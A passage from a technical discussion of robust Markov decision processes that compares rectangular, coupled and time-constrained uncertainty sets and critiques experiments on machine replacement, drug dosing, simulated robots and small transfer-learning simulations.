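Learning is useful only if the environment stays the same. When p can be 0 or 1 and the adversary may choose it again at every visit to s0, past results don't help predict the next one. Grand-Clément shows that the equal mixture is then optimal, so the best guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37.

For convex rectangular sets, the adversary gains nothing from being able to change the kernel over time. Against a stationary policy, the adversary faces the decision process described earlier, in which some stationary choice is always optimal. A fixed kernel can thus do as much damage as any sequence of changing kernels, so the best stationary policy has the same guarantee against both. No other policy can do better against a changing adversary, because that adversary could also keep the kernel fixed, and stationary policies are already the best against a fixed kernel.

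Knowing that the environment never changes does not help a user plan with a convex rectangular set. To benefit from it, the user would need a set that links states or leaves out intermediate kernels, and planning is hard for most such sets.

Over a coupled set, an adversary that can change the environment over time can lower the return much more than one that must keep it fixed. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and one action, where staying in the same state earns 1 and moving earns 0. The probability λ that the next state is s0 is the same from both states. With γ = 0.9 and a start in s0, the worst fixed λ is about 0.47, which gives a return of 4.99. An adversary that alternates between λ = 0 and λ = 1 can make the process move at every step without seeing the current state, so the return is 0.

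### Limiting the speed of change

Many environments change gradually, as when wind shifts or parts wear out over months. One can model this by limiting how much the shared parameter can change at each step.

Suppose that on the two-crossing route p can start anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 and change by at most c before the second crossing. The adversary starts at 0.3 and raises p by c, so the route is worth 0.3 × (0.7 − c). If staying at home is worth 0.15, the traveller goes as long as c is less than 0.2. The ten-crossing route, which alternates the two types of crossing, has the following values.

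| Largest change in p per step | Guaranteed value of the ten-crossing route |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed) | 4.08 |
| 0.05 | 2.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 (free to jump) | 0.059 |

The order of the crossings also matters. If the adversary needs a high p at the first five crossings and a low p at the last five, p has time to drift from one end of its range to the other. With a largest change of 0.1, the guarantee is then about 0.17 instead of 1.89. Limiting how fast p can change helps most when the adversary would have to reverse direction often.

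*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine et al., 2024) builds such a limit into the model. A vector of parameters, such as the masses and friction coefficients of a simulated robot, determines the whole kernel, and the adversary can move this vector only a short distance at each step. Adding the current vector to the state makes the recursion work again, because the adversary's options then depend only on the enlarged state. In the crossings example, the state must include the value of p at the first crossing, because that value determines how low the success probability can be at the second.

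The decision maker usually can't see these parameters, so Zouitine and colleagues train three versions of the policy and test them on simulated robots. One sees the true parameters, which a simulator can provide. Another sees only the current state. The third also sees the previous state and action, so it observes one transition and can infer some information about the parameters from it. The speed limit ensures that this information is still nearly right at the next step.

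## How much return do rectangular policies lose in experiments?

The measured losses are modest on small problems and larger on simulated robots. Under the nominal kernel, an s-rectangular policy earned up to 2 per cent less than the best policy on a maintenance problem and 8 to 10 per cent less on a medical one. On the robots, training against an adversary that could change the robot at every step improved average return about a third as much as training against a slow-moving adversary. However, the sets compared in these experiments also differ in size, and the choice of test kernels sometimes favours one set over another.

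### Two small problems with an s-rectangular baseline

Goyal and Grand-Clement compare their factor-based sets with s-rectangular ones on a machine-replacement problem from Delage and Mannor, which Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also studied. The machine has eight states of wear and two repair states, one for a normal repair and one for a long repair. In each period, the operator either repairs the machine or does nothing. The machine earns 20 per period until it reaches the last state of wear, where it earns nothing, and 18 or 10 while under repair. The discount factor is 0.8.

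In both uncertainty sets, each probability is within τ of its nominal value. Goyal and Grand-Clement rescale returns so that the nominal policy, which is optimal under the nominal kernel, earns 100 under that kernel. The table gives the results for τ = 0.09.

| | Factor-set policy | s-rectangular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return under the nominal kernel | 100.00 | 97.81 |
| Worst case over the policy's own set | 90.04 | 86.62 |
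| Mean over 10,000 random kernels, low-rank perturbations | 99.86 | 97.69 |
| Mean over 10,000 random kernels, independent perturbations | 97.55 | 95.79 |

The low-rank perturbations have the same kind of structure as the factor model, and the independent ones do not.

The factor-set policy was identical to the nominal policy at every τ tested, so the comparison is between a robust policy and a non-robust one. The nominal policy's worst-case return over the s-rectangular set is 85.46. The s-rectangular policy raises that by 1.16 but loses 2.19 under the nominal kernel. At τ = 0.05 it loses only 0.72. Goyal and Grand-Clement suggest that guarding against deviations may be unnecessary in this problem.

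In their other problem, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five health states. A sixth state is death. The low dose gives the highest reward per period and the high dose the lowest. The discount factor is 0.95.

| τ | Policy | Nominal kernel | Own worst case | Mean, low-rank | Mean, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | factor set | 100.00 | 50.26 | 98.66 | 82.08 |
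| 0.05 | s-rectangular | 91.48 | 52.09 | 90.16 | 74.52 |
| 0.09 | factor set | 92.92 | 36.56 | 91.26 | 73.77 |
| 0.09 | s-rectangular | 89.56 | 38.69 | 87.26 | 64.94 |

Robustness matters more here, since at τ = 0.09 the nominal policy's return can fall from 100 to 35.63 over the factor set and to 31.51 over the s-rectangular set. The s-rectangular policy earns up to 8.8 points less than the factor-set policy under the nominal kernel and in both random tests, but its worst-case guarantee is higher. At τ = 0.09 it gives up 10.4 points under the nominal kernel to gain 7.2 in the worst case, while the factor-set policy gives up 7.1 to gain 0.9.

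The s-rectangular policy is more conservative in terms of lost return but less conservative in terms of its guarantee. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is the less conservative model. The random tests support that, but the published results are only averages over kernels scattered around the nominal one. A policy built for bad kernels will usually look poor on such an average, so a low percentile of the 10,000 returns would have been a better test of how well it protects against them.

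### How much of the gap comes from the size of the sets?

The two sets use the same τ but have different limits on the total deviation. With S states and A actions, the entries of each factor may change by at most √S·τ in total, while the s-rectangular set allows a total change of at most √(SA)·τ across all the actions of a state. For the machine, these limits are 3.16τ and 4.47τ.

A deterministic policy uses only one action in each state, so the s-rectangular adversary can spend the state's whole budget on that action's row. It can then make any change to the row that the factor set allows, and larger ones. Apart from small errors in fitting the factors, every deterministic policy's worst case is therefore no higher over the s-rectangular set than over the factor set. The order of the nominal policy's two values, 90.04 and 85.46, follows from the budgets and would be the same in any problem.

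Interpolating between the published values gives an estimate of how a smaller s-rectangular set would have performed. With τ of about 0.061, such a set gives the nominal machine policy the same worst case, 90.04, as the factor set with τ = 0.09. The ratio between the two deviations is 1.48, compared with the √2, or 1.41, that the difference in budgets alone would give. At the smaller τ, the s-rectangular policy would earn about 98.9 under the nominal kernel, which halves its loss.

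Set size explains less in the medical problem. The s-rectangular set needs a τ of about 0.076 to match the factor set at 0.09, although its budget is √3 times as large. This is probably because both sets have the same limit on single probabilities. To raise the probability of death by τ, the adversary must lower other probabilities by τ in total, which uses 2τ of the budget. Both budgets allow this for a single action, so the extra budget of the s-rectangular set allows only smaller changes elsewhere.

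The same arithmetic explains why the s-rectangular policy has a higher guarantee. Suppose the doctor chooses among the three doses with equal probability. Raising the probability of death by τ for all three would require a budget of 6τ, but the state's budget is only 4.24τ, so the average probability of death can rise by at most 0.71τ. In the factor set, the average can rise by the full τ whatever the doctor does.

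Neither experiment includes an (s,a)-rectangular policy. The natural (s,a)-rectangular set would give each row the same limits as a factor, τ for each entry and √S·τ in total. By the reasoning above, the nominal machine policy's worst case over that set is between 85.46 and 90.04 at τ = 0.09.

A tighter (s,a)-rectangular set, the factor set's own (s,a)-rectangular extension, would match the factor set exactly. The equality described earlier applies to these two sets because the rewards in both problems depend only on the state and the action. Planning against the extension would also have returned the nominal machine policy, with no loss.

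The experiments in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* compare the speed of algorithms, so they don't measure the advantage of s-rectangular policies over (s,a)-rectangular ones.

### Adversaries that can change a robot at every step

The strongest evidence that rectangular-style training lowers return comes from larger problems with continuous states. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) uses five simulated robots, each with three uncertain physical parameters scaled between 0 and 1.

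The main baseline, M2TD3, is an existing method that trains a neural-network policy against an adversary. Like most such methods, it lets the adversary choose new parameters at each step regardless of the previous ones. In principle, this adversary can do as much harm as the (s,a)-rectangular extension allows, so M2TD3 policies are the closest in these experiments to (s,a)-rectangular ones. The new method, TC-M2TD3, uses the same algorithm but limits the change in the parameters to 0.001 per step, so a parameter needs at least 1,000 steps to cross its range.

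Each score is an average over the robots and ten training runs, scaled so that TD3's return is 0 and M2TD3's is 1. TD3 is a standard non-robust method that trains on the default parameters. Domain randomisation trains on randomly drawn parameters and has no adversary.

| Method | Worst case, parameters drift by 0.001 per step | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
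| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| TC-M2TD3, sees only the state | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| TC-M2TD3, also sees the previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| TC-M2TD3, also sees the parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The fixed-parameter tests use a grid of 1,000 settings for each robot. In these tests, the version of TC-M2TD3 that sees only the state has almost the same worst-case return as M2TD3, and its gain in average return over TD3 is nearly three times as large. If the parameters stay fixed, a user who chooses M2TD3 would therefore lose much of that average return and, on this evidence, gain no worst-case protection. Limiting how fast the parameters can change also helped RARL, another adversarial method, whose average score with fixed parameters rose from −0.30 to 1.53.

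The drift test is less informative because its adversary has the same speed limit as the one TC-M2TD3 trained against. Zouitine and colleagues also ran a test with parameters moving randomly by up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit, and their policies still did better than those from standard methods. That shows some tolerance of faster changes, though random changes are much milder than adversarial ones at the same speed.

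Averaging over robots hides a trade-off on the four-legged Ant. There, TC-M2TD3 scores 1.60 on average but −0.06 in the fixed-parameter worst case, no better than the non-robust policy, whereas M2TD3 does protect the Ant in that case. On the other four robots, TC-M2TD3 scores higher than M2TD3 on both measures, but the Humanoid results vary so much between runs that they are weak evidence.

The scoring formula also exaggerates gains on robots where M2TD3 improves little on TD3, because it divides by the difference between the two. In the drift test, TC-M2TD3 scores 5.16 on the Hopper but only 1.38 on the Walker.

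Training quality also affects the scores. The version that sees the previous state and action could ignore them, so with perfect training it would do at least as well in the drift test as the version without them. Instead, it scores 2.10 and the version without them scores 2.90. If training alone can produce a gap of 0.8, it may also explain part of the gap between M2TD3 and TC-M2TD3.

None of the three tests ran M2TD3 with a narrower range of parameters. An adversary that can jump anywhere within half the range might do about as much harm as one that drifts slowly through all of it. The tests therefore show that M2TD3's adversary was too strong for these robots, but not that limiting its jumps was the only way to weaken it.

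### Comparisons with policies that ignore uncertainty

Liu and Xu's linear mixture and d-rectangular simulations include only non-robust baselines, so they can't show that an (s,a)-rectangular policy would have done worse.

The d-rectangular simulation by Liu and Xu has five states, 16 actions and three steps. An action at the first step leads either to a goal state, which gives a reward of 1 in each remaining step, or to an intermediate state with smaller rewards. In the target domain, a move that would have reached the goal ends in the fail state with probability q. The learner's uncertainty set has a radius of 0.5 for the factor that leads to the goal, at the first step only, and zero for everything else. The test kernels shift the same factor at the same step.

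The non-robust learner earned more when the shift was small and much less when it was moderate or large. In the other test, a trader decides when to exercise an option whose price rises or falls by 2 per cent at each step. The probability of a rise is 0.5 in the source domain and between 0.15 and 0.85 in the target. The robust policies' returns were steadier across targets, and they beat the non-robust policy when a rise was much more likely than in the source, which is bad for the holder of this option.

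The five-state simulation is small enough to work out which policies other uncertainty sets would have produced. The calculation here uses the setting where an action's chance of reaching the goal ranges from 0 to 0.6, and ignores a 0.001 chance of failure in the source. At the end of the first step, the goal is worth 2, the intermediate state 1.44 and the fail state 0. The non-robust policy takes the action with the highest chance of reaching the goal.

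| Uncertainty set at the first step | Chance of the goal under the chosen action | Guaranteed return | Return at q = 0 | Return at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (non-robust) | 0.6 | none | 1.78 | 1.18 |
| Radius 0.5 on the goal factor | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Total-variation ball of radius 0.5 at every action | 0.6 | 0.78 | 1.78 | 1.18 |
| Total-variation ball of radius 0.3 at every action | 0.6 | 1.18 | 1.78 | 1.18 |
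| Ball with radius half the action's chance of the goal | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The third row of the table gives the sets the same stated radius, 0.5. This is unfair to the (s,a)-rectangular set, because a shift of 0.5 in the goal factor moves the riskiest action's transition distribution by only 0.3. The fourth row matches the sets by coverage, using a radius of 0.3 for the (s,a)-rectangular set because that is the smallest equal radius that includes every target with q up to 0.5.

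Neither of these sets changes the decision. Giving every action the same radius lets the adversary send the cautious action to the fail state as often as the risky one. No target domain does this, and it removes the cautious action's advantage. Tuning the shared radius doesn't help, because the robust policy still takes the risky action at any radius below 0.6, and all the actions tie from 0.6 upwards. The equal-radius set's guarantee is too pessimistic, yet the policy it produces is not cautious enough.

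The last row is also an (s,a)-rectangular set, and it does exactly as well as the d-rectangular one. Its radii are proportional to each action's exposure to the goal factor. Choosing these radies, like choosing the d-rectangular set, requires knowing which factor can shift and how much each action depends on it. In this simulation, a smaller radius would not have helped the rectangular set, but distributing the radius better over the actions would have.

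### Radii and test kernels

In Liu and Xu's linear mixture simulation, some test kernels lie outside the uncertainty sets. At the first step, the source domain gives three known modes the weights 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the target domain gives them the weights q, 1 − q and 0. For q above 0.1, the total-variation distance between these weights is q, so the radii of 0.35 and 0.7 cover shifts up to q = 0.35 and q = 0.7. The tests go up to q = 1.

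Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball gives zero weight to any mode whose nominal weight is zero, so balls around the true source weights contain none of the targets with q above 0. All the robust policies still beat the non-robust ones at large shifts, possibly because of estimation error, since even a small estimated weight on the first mode would let the adversary increase it. The experiment shows that robust policies can do well outside their uncertainty sets, but it doesn't test the guarantee there.

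Liu and Xu note that theory gives little help in choosing an uncertainty set. They suggest learning a policy for each of several distances and comparing the results in test environments. This is reasonable if such environments exist, but they assume the learner knows little about the target domain. An experiment that tunes one family of sets this way has to tune the rectangular sets it is compared with just as carefully, and has to do the tuning on kernels that are not used in the final test.

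In the experiments with Bayesian sets described earlier, Petrik and Russell instead matched sets by the confidence level of their guarantees, so each set was as large as its own method required.

All the sets tested in the complete decision problems are (s,a)-rectangular, so the differences in their results come entirely from size, position and shape. These differences can be large. In the earlier cart-pole results, reweighting one kind of ball raised the guarantee almost fivefold. An experiment that compares a new set with a single rectangular ball whose radius comes from a standard formula may therefore mainly measure how badly that formula suits the problem.
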